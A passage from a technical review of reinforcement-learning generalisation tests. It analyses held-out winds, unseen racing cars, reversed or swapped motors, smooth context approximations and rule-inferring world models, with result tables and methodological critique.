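|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −2.5 to 2.5 | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
| Hopper, Walker2d | −10 to 10 | −2.5 to 2.5 | −20 to 20 | −5 to 5 |

The earlier wind test on Ant changed the direction of a wind of constant strength. In this test, every unseen wind has at least one component outside its training range. The training winds fill a quarter of the test rectangle. In two-thirds of the remaining area, only one component is outside its range, so the test covers the region that the 2018 corner design left out. Grooten and colleagues divided the rectangle into a grid of up to 441 winds and averaged the return over the unseen ones. The table gives means and standard errors over five training runs.

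| Policy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| observation only | 5725 ± 1625 | 1274 ± 134 | 2496 ± 221 |
| with history | 8760 ± 162 | 1367 ± 68 | 1535 ± 144 |
| RMA | 9034 ± 634 | 1308 ± 46 | 2306 ± 222 |
| SPARC | 10,018 ± 476 | 1348 ± 54 | 2528 ± 264 |
| Oracle | 7821 ± 1157 | 1710 ± 99 | 2325 ± 576 |

SPARC has the highest mean score on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but neither lead is conclusive. On HalfCheetah, it leads RMA by 1.2 standard errors. On Walker2d, it scores only 32 points more than the policy that receives just the current observation, so the Walker2d results provide no evidence that inferring the wind helps.

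On Hopper, the Oracle had the highest average return, by about three standard errors. However, all the Hopper returns are low, given that a Hopper can collect about 1000 just by balancing for a whole episode. The average also combines returns from winds that help the robot and winds that hinder it. Grooten and colleagues found that Walker2d's returns are highest in winds that push it forwards.

They also compared several history lengths by return in the unseen winds, and 50 steps did best. If they chose the length from this comparison, the test winds influenced SPARC's design, though probably not much, since Kumar and colleagues had already used 50 steps.

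### How the researchers chose the unseen cars

Grooten and colleagues ranked all the cars by how unusual their specifications are, then held out the most unusual 20% for testing and trained on the rest. The specifications include mass, length, width, weight distribution, wheel radius, type of power source and drivetrain.

The ranking comes from an isolation forest, an algorithm that picks a random feature and a random cut-off, splits the cars into two groups, and repeats this until each car is alone. An unusual car tends to end up alone after few cuts. If car $x$ needs $E[h(x)]$ cuts on average over many repetitions, its anomaly score is

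$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c}$$

where $c$ is the number of cuts to expect in a data set of that size. A car that needs exactly $c$ cuts scores 0.5, and a car that separates much sooner scores closer to 1.

Because the score combines all the features, a car with ordinary mass can still be an outlier if it has a rare type of power source. Grooten and colleagues give a partial list of the features, which includes mass but not engine power. Their examples of held-out vehicles are a tiny, over-responsive racing kart, the extremely fast Dodge Tomahawk, and a Toyota pickup truck much heavier than most training cars. The test set therefore combines very light and very heavy vehicles.

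The score also doesn't account for how much each feature affects driving. Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024) describes how the developers of GT Sophy, the company's racing agent for the same game, estimated how strongly each of about 50 car features influenced the policy's actions. The drivetrain was among the most important features, while a car's dry weight poorly predicted its behaviour in a race. So a car that is an outlier mainly because of its weight may drive much like a training car.

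A random split would probably have been an easier test. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes 1,012 generated walking robots, with a random 20% held out for testing. Many robots in a random test set closely resemble training robots, whereas the outlier rule is designed to select cars that closely resemble few others.

### Laps with unseen cars

Grooten and colleagues measured the share of cars with which each policy completed a lap. They also divided the policy's lap time by that of the game's built-in driver, a conventional controller that follows a preset line. A ratio below 1 means the policy was faster, and a car with which it completed no lap counts as 2.0. The built-in driver completed laps with these cars, so a policy's failure isn't simply due to the car.

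The table gives means over three training runs. The percentages are consistent with 103 test cars on Grand Valley and the Nürburgring and 50 on Catalunya Rallycross, a short, partly dirt track.

| Policy | Grand Valley: laps completed | time ratio | Nürburgring: laps completed | time ratio | Rallycross: laps completed | time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| observation only | 95.2% | 1.064 | 81.9% | 1.175 | 100% | 0.956 |
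| with history | 92.6% | 1.083 | 86.7% | 1.120 | 99.3% | 0.955 |
| RMA | 97.1% | 1.056 | 78.0% | 1.300 | 100% | 0.967 |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 1.049 | 89.0% | 1.120 | 100% | 0.963 |
| Oracle | 90.9% | 1.135 | 89.6% | 1.118 | 85.3% | 1.135 |

On Grand Valley, SPARC failed with two cars on average and RMA with three. On the 25-kilometre Nürburgring, SPARC failed with about 11 and RMA with about 23. Most of that gap was already present on the training cars, where SPARC completed laps with 95.9% and RMA with 88.0%, so RMA had learned this track less well, regardless of its ability to generalise.

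SPARC's time ratios are good because it finishes more often. Without the 2.0 penalties for not finishing, its average ratio is 1.03 on Grand Valley and 1.01 on the Nürburgring, compared with 1.01 and 0.99 for the policy with history. SPARC's average may be higher because it finished with some difficult, slow cars that the other policy couldn't drive, but the scores don't show that SPARC drives faster.

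The Oracle had the best time ratio on the training cars on all three tracks, but the worst completion rate on unseen cars on two of them. It differs from the observation-only policy in one input, the car's true specifications. This input raised completion on unseen cars from 81.9% to 89.6% on the Nürburgring, but lowered it from 100% to 85.3% on Rallycross. The Oracle's results are therefore not an upper limit on the other policies' performance. Perhaps the Oracle responds badly to specifications unlike any it received in training.

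Grooten and colleagues also tried letting SPARC's expert policy collect the training data. On the Nürburgring, this lowered completion on unseen cars from 89.0% to 85.4%. Results on the training cars were similar (96.9% against 95.9%), so testing on those cars alone would not have revealed the drop.

### One car with adjustable power and mass

The same simulator also allows a continuous parameter split. Grooten and colleagues took one fairly standard racing car and scaled its power and mass separately, from 75% to 125% in training and from 50% to 150% in testing. Steps of 5% give 441 test settings, 121 inside the training range and 320 outside it.

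| Policy | Laps completed outside the range | Failures in 960 tests | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| observation only | 98.75% | 12 | 1.013 |
| with history | 98.33% | 16 | 1.014 |
| RMA | 99.17% | 8 | 1.000 |
| SPARC | 99.90% | 1 | 0.991 |
| Oracle | 99.27% | 7 | 0.996 |

The failure counts follow from the percentages, given 320 settings and three training runs. Because SPARC and RMA both completed every lap inside the training range, with the same time ratio of 0.981, their difference outside that range is better evidence of generalisation than their difference on the Nürburgring.

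RMA and the two policies without context information failed mainly when the car was light and powerful. At 150% power and 50% mass, the car's power-to-weight ratio is three times normal, while the highest ratio in training is 1.67 times normal. At 150% power and 150% mass, the ratio is normal, although that combination is just as far outside the training range.

### New physics on top of new cars

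In March 2025, a game update slightly changed how all the cars move. Grooten and colleagues took policies trained before the update and tested them on Grand Valley under both versions of the game. This experiment has results for all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, whereas the crippled HalfCheetah tests covered only two. The table shows the share of cars that completed a lap.

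| Policy | Training cars, old physics | Unseen cars, old physics | Training cars, new physics | Unseen cars, new physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| observation only | 100% | 93.2% | 89.1% | 74.8% |
| with history | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.3% | 72.8% |
| RMA | 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 81.6% |
| SPARC | 100% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Oracle | 100% | 93.2% | 99.8% | 91.3% |

For every policy except SPARC, the two changes together hurt performance more than the sum of their separate effects, though the difference was small for the Oracle. RMA lost about 4 points with the unseen cars, 4 with the new physics, and 18 with both. Testing each change separately would have greatly underestimated this loss.

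SPARC lost only 3 points. Grooten and colleagues attribute this to its ability to infer unfamiliar dynamics, but the other results don't fully fit that explanation. The policy with history did worst, although it could also have adapted, and the Oracle lost almost nothing on the training cars despite having no history and no information about the update. Every percentage for the unseen cars corresponds to a whole number out of 103, so the table probably shows one training run per method, and chance may have affected the results.

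### The advantages of a large catalogue

One extra failure changes the success rate by 11 percentage points in a test with nine variants, but by only one point in a test with 103 cars. If a policy passes every case, the 95% lower bound on the share of cases it can handle is 72% for nine randomly drawn variants and 97% for 103. Unusual cars aren't a random draw, though, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to the next cars added to the game. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), GT Sophy's coverage rose from about 340 cars in 2023 to well over 500. Each new car could serve as a test for policies trained before its release.

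Generated catalogues can be far larger. For *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built about a million simulated robot arms and randomly held out some of the arms and scenes for testing. Their policy succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 test episodes, compared with 57.9% for the best baseline. With that many episodes, the standard error from chance is about one percentage point for each figure. The policy learned by imitating planned motions rather than by reinforcement learning, but the test design would work for either. Each test task came from a recording in which a planner had succeeded with the same arm, so all the tasks were possible.

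A large catalogue also lets researchers vary the number of training items. For the generated walking robots, the return on unseen four- and six-legged robots levelled off at around 100 training robots, but the return on unseen humanoids was still rising at several times that number. Each policy learned by imitating specialists trained with reinforcement learning.

Researchers can also check whether failures are related to measured properties, such as whether the cars that failed are mostly light or have the same drivetrain. Plotting the completion rate against the anomaly score would give a degradation curve for cars, even though they don't lie on a single numerical scale. Grooten and colleagues published averages rather than a list of the failures. Two failures on Grand Valley would be too few for such an analysis, and even RMA's 23 on the Nürburgring should be interpreted cautiously, because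 with 50 features some are likely to match the failures by chance.

### Whether a car is a discrete variant

A car is more like a point in a space with dozens of dimensions than a discrete variant such as a disabled joint. Its mass, length and wheel radius are continuous, so a car could fall halfway between two others, but the space is partly discrete because drivetrain and power source are categories. A car's specifications show which training cars it resembles, while its name alone would be as uninformative as the environment number that Oracle-ID received in the wind tests.

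With so many dimensions, it matters less whether a test counts as interpolation or extrapolation. Suppose that each car has 50 independent numerical features, and that 412 training cars and one test car come from the same distribution. The test car has the highest or lowest value of a given feature with probability 2/413, so the chance that it lies outside the training range on at least one feature is

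$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{413}\right)^{50} \approx 22\%$$

Real features are correlated, which lowers this figure. But a car can also lie outside the convex hull when each of its values is in range, if it combines them in an unfamiliar way. Even a randomly chosen test car would therefore often count as extrapolation, though it might not be hard to drive. Its distance from the training cars, and the features on which it differs, are more informative than whether it lies outside the hull.

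The adjustable racing car suggests a way to find out why a policy fails on an unseen car. A researcher could take a held-out car that the policy can't drive and move its power and mass step by step towards those of a training car. If the policy starts completing laps as the values get closer, the problem lies in the car's power and mass. If it still fails when both match, the cause must be something else, such as drivetrain or weight distribution.

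## When a change of dynamics calls for a different behaviour

A designer can't tell whether a policy must act differently when a parameter changes just by knowing that the parameter is continuous. The current in the Swimmer tests could point in any direction, yet a single policy beat the specialists in every test. Wiring a motor backwards is a discrete change, and it reverses the effect of every command sent to it. Whether the old behaviour still works may matter more than the size and type of the physical change.

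### Policy overlap

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, sort sets of contexts by whether one policy can do well in all of them. The policies they consider receive only the current state, with no context and no memory. Let $\bar J_c(\pi)$ be the return of such a policy in context $c$, rescaled so that fixed lower and upper bounds for the task become 0 and 1, and let $\pi_c^*$ be the best policy for that context. A set of contexts is non-overlapping if there is a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every policy without context information satisfies

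$$\max_{c}\left[\bar J_c(\pi_c^*)-\bar J_c(\pi)\right]\ge\varepsilon$$

This means any policy that can't tell the contexts apart loses at least $\varepsilon$ in one of them. A set that doesn't meet this condition is overlapping. The expression in brackets is the optimality gap for one context, and the definition uses the largest gap across contexts, not the average.

Taken literally, the definition makes almost every set of robots non-overlapping, because any loss above zero is enough. If the best compromise policy for a light and a heavy Hopper loses 0.001 on one of them, the two masses count as non-overlapping, even though the loss is too small to matter in practice. Benad and colleagues call their definition conceptual and assign the labels partly by how well policies without context information performed. The smallest achievable worst-case loss would be more informative than the label,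 since it measures how much a policy can gain by recognising the context.

### Thresholds in a range, and switches that change nothing

One of the tasks that Benad and colleagues use has a single state $x$, which the policy should keep near zero. An action $a$ changes $x$ at the rate

$$\dot x = c_1 a + c_2 a^2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the context. Suppose that actions lie between −1 and 1, that $x$ is currently positive and that $c_2 = 0$. The policy then has to make $\dot x$ negative.

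| $c_1$ | Effect of $a = -1$ | Effect of $a = 1$ | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 2 | negative |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | negative |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | positive |

Reducing $c_1$ from 2 to 0.2 makes the action ten times weaker, but the same direction still works. Changing $c_1$ from 0.2 to −0.2 is a much smaller step, but it reverses the direction that works.

Thresholds can also occur at less obvious values. With $c_1 = 1$, the action −1 changes $x$ at the rate $-1 + c_2$. The rate has the right sign at $c_2 = 0.5$ but the wrong sign at $c_2 = 1.5$, where a weaker action of −0.3 still works. Neither parameter changes sign, so a designer who looks only at the ranges could easily miss the threshold at $c_2 = 1$.

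The best action jumps when $c_1$ crosses zero, but the return changes continuously. When $c_1$ is 0.01 or −0.01, no action moves $x$ much, so choosing the wrong direction lowers the return only slightly. The loss grows gradually as $c_1$ moves away from zero. A motor that is either normal or reversed has no such intermediate settings, because every command acts at full strength in one direction or the other.

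A discrete change can also leave the best action unchanged. In another task, a point mass has one motor for horizontal force and one for vertical force, and the context may swap the two, so that the command $(a_x, a_y)$ produces the force $(a_y, a_x)$. If the mass is at rest and the goal lies diagonally up and to the right, the best first command is (1, 1) with or without the swap. But if the goal lies directly to the right, the swap makes the command (1, 0) push the mass upwards instead. Overlap therefore depends on both the contexts and the task.

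| Type of change | Best behaviour stays the same | Best behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| continuous | direction of the Swimmer's current | $c_1$ crosses zero |
| discrete | swapped motors, goal on the diagonal | swapped motors, goal to the right |

A disabled joint may or may not call for a different behaviour. If a six-legged robot has a gait that tolerates the loss of any one motor, it doesn't need to work out which motor has failed.

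### A benchmark with reversed and swapped motors

Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark to include both kinds of context set. They judged that no single policy without context information does well in nine of its 14 environments. Five of these nine can reverse the motors, three can swap them, and the ninth is the task with $c_1$ and $c_2$. The other five vary only ordinary physical parameters, such as gravity and motor strength for Hopper and Walker2d. The table shows some of the splits.

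| Environment | Context | Training | Extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| point mass, non-overlapping | mass | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.5 or 1.5–2.0 |
| | motors | normal or swapped | normal or swapped |
| CartPole, non-overlapping | pole length | 0.3–0.85 | 0.1–0.3 or 0.85–2.0 |
| | motor | normal or reversed | normal or reversed |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$, weakly non-overlapping | both | −5 to 5 | −10 to −5 or 5 to 10 |
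| point mass, overlapping | mass and friction | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.5 or 1.5–2.0 |
| ball in cup, overlapping | gravity | 8–12 | 1–8 or 12–20 |
| | length of the string | 0.24–0.36 | 0.1–0.24 or 0.36–0.5 |

Training includes both normal and reversed motors, so the benchmark never holds out the discrete change. It tests whether the policy can recognise which kind of motor a robot has when the pole length or mass is new. To test a new discrete variant, Benad and colleagues would have had to train with normal motors only.

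The method begins with a context encoder that turns recent transitions into eight numbers. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, converts these numbers into the weights of a small extra layer. The policy, the network that estimates returns and the model that predicts the next state all contain this layer and share its weights. Only the prediction task trains the encoder and the hypernetwork. When the researchers also let the policy's training change the hypernetwork, returns fell almost to zero.

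They chose a hypernetwork because reversing a motor multiplies the best action by −1. They prove that an ordinary network with rectified linear units, given the state $s$ and a code $z$ as joint input, can't represent the product $s \cdot z$ exactly when both vary continuously. This limit doesn't apply to a known switch $c$ that is exactly 1 or −1. If $s$ lies between $-B$ and $B$, then $c \cdot s$ equals $|s + Bc| - B$, and two such units can compute the absolute value. The hypernetwork's advantage should therefore matter mainly when the policy has to infer the context and the code is noisy.

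The table shows normalised returns, averaged over the middle half of the results from ten training runs per environment. All four methods use 20 training contexts.

| Method | Information about the context | Non-overlapping: training | extrapolation | Overlapping: training | extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| domain randomisation | none | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| recurrent policy | its own history | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
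| context as an input | true values | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| shared hypernetwork | inferred code | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

On extrapolation, the shared hypernetwork scores almost twice as high as domain randomisation in the non-overlapping environments, but only 7% higher in the overlapping ones. Most of the larger difference is already present in training. A policy without memory or context can't learn to control both a normal motor and a reversed one, so its low test score has little to do with generalisation. The recurrent policy does almost as well as the one that receives the true context, which suggests that any reasonable way of inferring the context removes most of the problem.

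The generalisation gap is larger in the overlapping environments, where all four methods lose 29% to 31% of their training score on extrapolation, compared with 13% to 19% in the non-overlapping environments. Part of the reason may be that extrapolation moves both parameters outside the training range in the overlapping environments, but only a single parameter in all but one of the non-overlapping environments. Strong gravity may also limit what any policy can achieve. Overlap therefore predicted whether a policy needed to recognise the context, but not how much performance it lost in new contexts.

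The label also hides large differences within each class. Comparing the training returns of domain randomisation and the shared hypernetwork gives a rough measure of how much the contexts overlap in each environment:

| Environment | Domain randomisation | Shared hypernetwork | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| point mass, reversed motors | 17 | 78 | 22% |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 63 | 183 | 34% |
| HalfCheetah, reversed motors | 319 | 484 | 66% |
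| CartPole, reversed motor | 658 | 972 | 68% |
| Walker, gravity and motor strength | 907 | 915 | 99% |

Lacking context information hurts a policy more on the continuous task with $c_1$ and $c_2$, which Benad and colleagues call only weakly non-overlapping, than on HalfCheetah or CartPole with reversed motors. Again, whether a parameter is continuous or discrete is a poor predictor of how much a policy needs context information.

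An encoder can also ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. For the point mass with reversible motors, the shared hypernetwork's codes point in nearly the same direction at every mass, but in clearly different directions for normal and reversed motors. These codes contain less information about the context than those of a simpler version of the method, yet the returns are higher. A policy needs information about the context only if the best action depends on it, although earlier studies presented codes that vary smoothly with mass or wind as evidence of good generalisation. *Before We Adapt* (2026) similarly observes that when agents learn a series of tasks, their ability to reuse a learned behaviour depends strongly on whether their internal representation preserves what the behaviours in different physical contexts have in common.

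### Estimating nearby robots from a single one

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, make the opposite assumption, that dynamics and rewards change smoothly with the context. If so, a designer can train on one robot and approximate how similar robots would have moved.

Their method modifies the Bellman equation, the standard relation by which a learning algorithm estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Let $f$ be the next state and $R$ the reward, both of which depend on the context $c$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, and let $\delta = c - c_0$ be the difference between $c$ and the only training context, $c_0$. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the dynamics and the reward with straight-line approximations around $c_0$:

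$$\tilde s' = f + \delta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}$$

$$\tilde R = R + \delta\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right)$$

$$Q(s,a,c) = \tilde R + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\tilde s',c)}\,Q(\tilde s',a',c)$$

The right-hand sides of the first two lines use the values and derivatives of $f$ and $R$ at $c_0$. In the second line, $\partial R/\partial c$ is the direct effect of the context on the reward, and the product after it is the effect through the changed next state. The method takes recorded transitions from the training robot, picks a slightly different context for each, and corrects the next state and reward to match. The algorithm then trains on the corrected data. The correction requires the derivatives, which a designer can get from the equations of motion or from a simulator that computes them. The policy also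 receives the context as an input, so the user has to know the context's value in the test.

A linear approximation's accuracy depends on how much the robot differs from the training robot. Suppose a unit push increases a body's speed by $1/m$, where $m$ is its mass, and training uses $m = 1$. The linear approximation around $m = 1$ is then $2 - m$.

| Mass | True gain in speed | Straight-line estimate | Error |
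|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.033 |
| 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 3.0 | 0.333 | −1.000 | 1.333 |

Near the training mass, doubling the distance from it makes the error almost four times as large. At three times the normal mass, the estimate has the wrong sign. A policy trained on such data would learn to push backwards to go forwards, although the best direction never changed. Using $1/m$ as the context instead of $m$ would make the estimate exact at every mass, so a designer can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different context variable for the same robots.

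Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the error in the estimated value is at most a constant times $\lVert c-c_0\rVert^2$. The theorem for deterministic dynamics requires bounded second derivatives of $f$ and $R$. The policy must also be smooth, in the sense that its output changes by at most $L_\pi$ times the change in its input. A third condition limits the discount factor:

$$\gamma < \frac{1}{\left(\lVert Df\rVert + \lVert D^2f\rVert\,\lVert c-c_0\rVert\right)(1+L_\pi)}$$

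This last condition is very restrictive. In the simplest of their control tasks, the next state is $s + a + c$, so $\lVert Df\rVert$ is at least 1 and $\gamma(1+L_\pi)$ must be below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value in Benad and colleagues' experiments, $L_\pi$ would have to be about 0.01 or less, which means the policy would hardly respond to its state. For policies that control real tasks, the support comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

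That simple task also has an abrupt change in the best action. The reward is $s' \cdot c$, so the best action is the sign of $c$, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero even though the dynamics are smooth. A smooth policy can't make that jump, but it can come close while losing little reward. In one dimension, a policy that outputs $10c$, cut off at −1 and 1, loses at most 0.025 in reward on the current step, because the action has little effect on the reward where the policy is wrong. In the experiment, the method did about as well as domain randomisation over nearby contexts, and much better than training on one context alone.

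### Where a smooth approximation must fail

A linear approximation can't predict what happens beyond a kink in the dynamics. Consider a block that moves only if the push exceeds a friction threshold $\mu$. With a push of 1, the block's gain in speed is $1-\mu$ when $\mu$ is below 1, and zero otherwise. If training uses $\mu = 1.2$, the block never moves, and changing $\mu$ slightly makes no difference, so the derivative of the gain with respect to $\mu$ is zero. The approximation therefore predicts that the block stays still at $\mu = 0.8$, where it would slide. Walking robots encounter similar kinks whenever a foot slips, lands or lifts off.

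A context that is only a label, such as the name of a disabled joint, has no derivative at all. But a reversed motor doesn't have to be a label. If the next state is $s + ca$ and training uses a gain of $c_0 = 1$, the straight-line estimate for $c = -1$ is

$$s + a + a\,(-1-1) = s - a$$

which is exactly right. In this case, the approximation handles a complete reversal better than a threefold increase in mass.

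The policy would still not learn to handle the reversal with the settings that Chapman and colleagues used. They generated contexts at a distance of 0.1 from the training context, which would cover gains from 0.9 to 1.1, where the best action has the same sign. Increasing the distance to 2 would produce correct transitions for the reversed motor, but only from states that the normal robot visits. A robot with reversed motors may soon reach very different states.

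Chapman and colleagues got mixed results when they changed the dynamics. They trained ten policies per method and tested each in 64 episodes. On a pendulum with a variable target position, their method and domain randomisation outperformed single-context training when gravity changed, but all three did about equally well when the pendulum's length changed. When the pendulum's mass exceeded about 1.6, single-context training did best. It also did best on a CartPole task with changed gravity, which the researchers attribute to test values very far from the training context.

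In their HalfCheetah and Ant experiments, the context is the speed or direction in which the robot should run. Only the reward changes, so these results don't concern unseen dynamics. The method did about as well as domain randomisation on most of these goals, but single-context training again did best for HalfCheetah speeds above 2.6.

### New values, new pairs and a new gate

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of novelty in one simulated world. An agent moves on a 17 × 17 grid with obstacles, and hidden rules alter its commands. For example, a rule may rotate every command by 90° or add a wind that pushes the agent south. The researchers trained a world model to predict the next image from the current image, a command and up to 256 transitions produced by random actions under the same rules. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so these transitions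 are its only source of information about the rules.

They held out the following:

- **Values.** Training covers many versions of each type of rule and leaves out one, such as moving two cells per command when one and three remain, or a particular rotation.
- **Pairs.** Training covers nine rules one at a time, and the test combines two of them. All ten test pairs are held-out combinations.
- **A gate.** In the test, an invisible gate blocks horizontal movement in even rows. Training includes gates on odd rows and on columns, so this is a new version of a familiar type of rule rather than an entirely new mechanism.

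The table gives the share of correct predictions and the share of goals reached when a planner used the model. The first row is the average over the 12 held-out values other than the gate.

| Held out | Prediction: no transitions | 256 transitions | Goals reached: no transitions | 256 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values | 37% | 92% | 13% | 49% |
| pairs | 32% | 69% | 8% | 42% |
| even-row gate | 67% | 87% | 13% | 31% |

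In the main experiment on unseen pairs, providing transitions raised accuracy from 31.6% to 69.3%. The improvement came from information about the rules. In a separate set of models, transitions from a different map with the same rules were just as useful, raising accuracy from 31.8% to 69.1%. Transitions from the right map with the wrong rules lowered accuracy to 22.0% and the share of goals reached from 7.7% to 2.4%. Inferring the wrong rules was therefore worse than having no information, as it would be for a policy that mistakes a reversed motor for a normal one.

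Held-out pairs of rules look harder than held-out values, but the models tested on pairs had trained on only nine rules, while those tested on values had trained on at least 42. In another grid world, with a key and a locked door, training included some pairs and triples of rules as well as single ones, and accuracy on four unseen combinations rose from 23% to 94%. Practice with other combinations may account for much of the difference, although the worlds and rules also differ.

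The 87% accuracy reported for the gate is misleading. The 64 test maps supply 64 predictions each, or 4096 in total, and the gate blocks the agent in 507 of them. On those 507, accuracy fell from 52.6% without transitions to 0.4% with 256 transitions, because the model predicted that the agent would move through the gate. Accuracy on the other predictions must have been above 99%. A model that ignored the gate entirely would be right 87.6% of the time, practically the same as the reported score.

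The model probably treated the new rule as the familiar one that fits most of the evidence. If the gate blocks moves as often in the recorded transitions as in the test, about 32 of the 256 transitions show the agent stopping, and the rest look like ordinary movement. Averaging over all cases hid this failure because the new rule changes the result in only one case out of eight. A designer can expose it by scoring those cases separately.

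### Correct predictions and successful control

Most of Yan and colleagues' scores measure prediction, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that an agent can reach its goal. When each command moved the agent two cells, the model predicted 87.8% of next positions correctly, but the planner reached only 8.9% of the goals. For the unseen 90° rotation, the figures were 98.9% and 65.1%.

The planner simulates sequences of four commands and uses another network to estimate how far each predicted image is from the goal. That network learned distances from ordinary movement of one cell at a time, so its estimates can mislead an agent that jumps two cells. When the researchers replaced its estimates with the true distances and matched each prediction to an actual position, the planner reached 99.5% of the goals under the rotation and 40.6% with two-cell moves. Much of the shortfall therefore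 came from how the planner used the predictions.

More training widened the gap between prediction and control on unseen pairs of rules. At the largest training budget, recorded transitions raised accuracy by 34.5 percentage points, almost the same as the best gain at any budget. But the gain in goals reached fell from a peak of 45.9 points to 26.6. The model kept improving on the single rules it trained on, while its predictions for the pairs became less precise. The gain in goals reached also fell with the true distances, so the distance network wasn't the only cause.

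Yan and colleagues also tested control when changing a continuous parameter reverses the best action. They trained a model on a point mass whose motors multiply each command by −3, −2, 2 or 3, then tested it at −4 and 4. With 256 transitions, the share of goals reached rose from 22% to 48% at −4 and from 10% to 53% at 4. As in Benad and colleagues' benchmark, training had covered both directions, so the model only had to identify the direction and extrapolate to a larger multiplier. Training a model only on multipliers of 2 and 3 and testing it at −2 would show whether it can handle a reversal that was absent from training.

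## Comparing the two kinds of split: controls, scoring and inference

Published tests of continuous ranges and discrete variants usually differ in other ways too, so a policy that copes with unfamiliar masses but fails with disabled joints doesn't show that discrete variants are harder. The table compares ten tests. "New factor" means that the test changes something that training kept constant, such as whether a joint works. "New behaviour" means that one fixed policy does clearly worse than a policy chosen to suit each context.

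| Study and robot | Held out | Distance from training | New factor? | New behaviour? | Test contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues, HalfCheetah | corners of three ranges | begins at the edge of the range | no | not measured | 1,000 |
| Jeong and colleagues, Walker2d | lowest and highest masses | at least 20% below or 28% above | no | not measured | 10 |
| Lee and colleagues, HalfCheetah (moderate) | masses and damping | 20% to 47% beyond the range | no | not measured | 16 |
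| Raileanu and colleagues, Swimmer | current directions | 18° to 54° | no | no | 5 |
| Raileanu and colleagues, Ant-wind | wind directions | 18° to 54° | no | yes | 5 |
| Grooten and colleagues, adjustable car | power and mass | up to 33% below or 20% above | no | apparently little | 320 |
| Grooten and colleagues, unseen cars | most unusual 20% of cars | anomaly score only | unclear | depends on the track | 103 |
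| Raileanu and colleagues, Ant-legs | upper leg segments | lengths not published | yes | not measured | 4 |
| Lee and colleagues, crippled HalfCheetah (moderate) | two joints, with masses and damping | undefined for joints | yes | not measured | 32 |
| Guo and Gao, six-legged robot | nine single motor failures | undefined | yes | perhaps not | 9 (3 distinct and new) |

The entry for the crippled HalfCheetah relies on the later, second-hand list of its joints.

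The last three tests use separately built variants and all introduce a factor that training never varied, unlike the six tests on numerical ranges. A low score on a disabled joint could therefore mean either that a policy can't generalise between unordered variants or that it failed because training never varied that joint. The variants also lack a common measure of distance from training, and two of the three tests have fewer than ten contexts. The crippled HalfCheetah changes mass and damping along with the joint. Half of the entries under "new behaviour" are marked "not measured" because few studies test each training policy in every test context.

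### Both kinds of change on the same robot

A fairer comparison would make both kinds of change to one robot and keep the training set the same. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes close. It includes 20 altered versions each of the standard Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Four scale the friction and four scale the gravity, by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. Six restrict a joint and six resize part of the body. Training uses only the standard robot, so all 20 versions introduce a new factor, whether the change is a number or a damaged part.

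ODRL gives every method some data from the altered robot, so it is not a zero-shot benchmark. In the main experiments, each method got 100,000 steps of practice on the altered robot and a million on the standard one. A designer could still use the same 80 robots for a zero-shot test.

The restricted joints also show that a discrete variant can often be placed on a continuous scale. The Ant's hips normally turn 30° to either side. The easy version limits them to 24°, the medium version to 15° and the hard version to 6°. A designer can add any angle in between and plot a degradation curve. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses these joints and describes the narrower ranges as a stronger mismatch in dynamics. However, a stronger mismatch does not always make the task harder. Lyu and colleagues found that almost all methods did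 quite well on the Ant with the most tightly restricted ankles.

Five times normal gravity and a hip that turns only 6° have no common unit, so one way to match them is by their effect on a reference policy. The designer trains a policy on the standard robot, then adjusts the gravity and the hip angle separately until that policy reaches, say, half of a specialist's return on each altered robot. If another method then recovers much more of the loss under high gravity than with restricted hips, a difference in the size of the two changes is less likely to be the reason.

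A method can also determine which kind of context its designers test. Mráz and Biedenkapp, who let the context drift during training episodes, adapted a racing task in which the context was originally the type of vehicle. They used a single car and varied the position of a payload instead, explaining that this suited their scheduling method. Unlike the type of vehicle, a payload's position can change gradually.

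When the context was the payload's sideways position and the policy could not observe it, the best schedule raised the typical return from 104 to 592. This large gain provides no evidence about unseen vehicles. The researchers disclosed the change and renamed the task. They could perhaps have kept the vehicle types for some schedules, since one schedule holds the context fixed for a while and then jumps to another value from a discrete set.

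### Four reference policies

A low return in a test context has several possible causes, and four reference policies help to separate them:

- **A specialist for each test context.** If it also scores low, the robot itself may be too weak or too damaged to do better.
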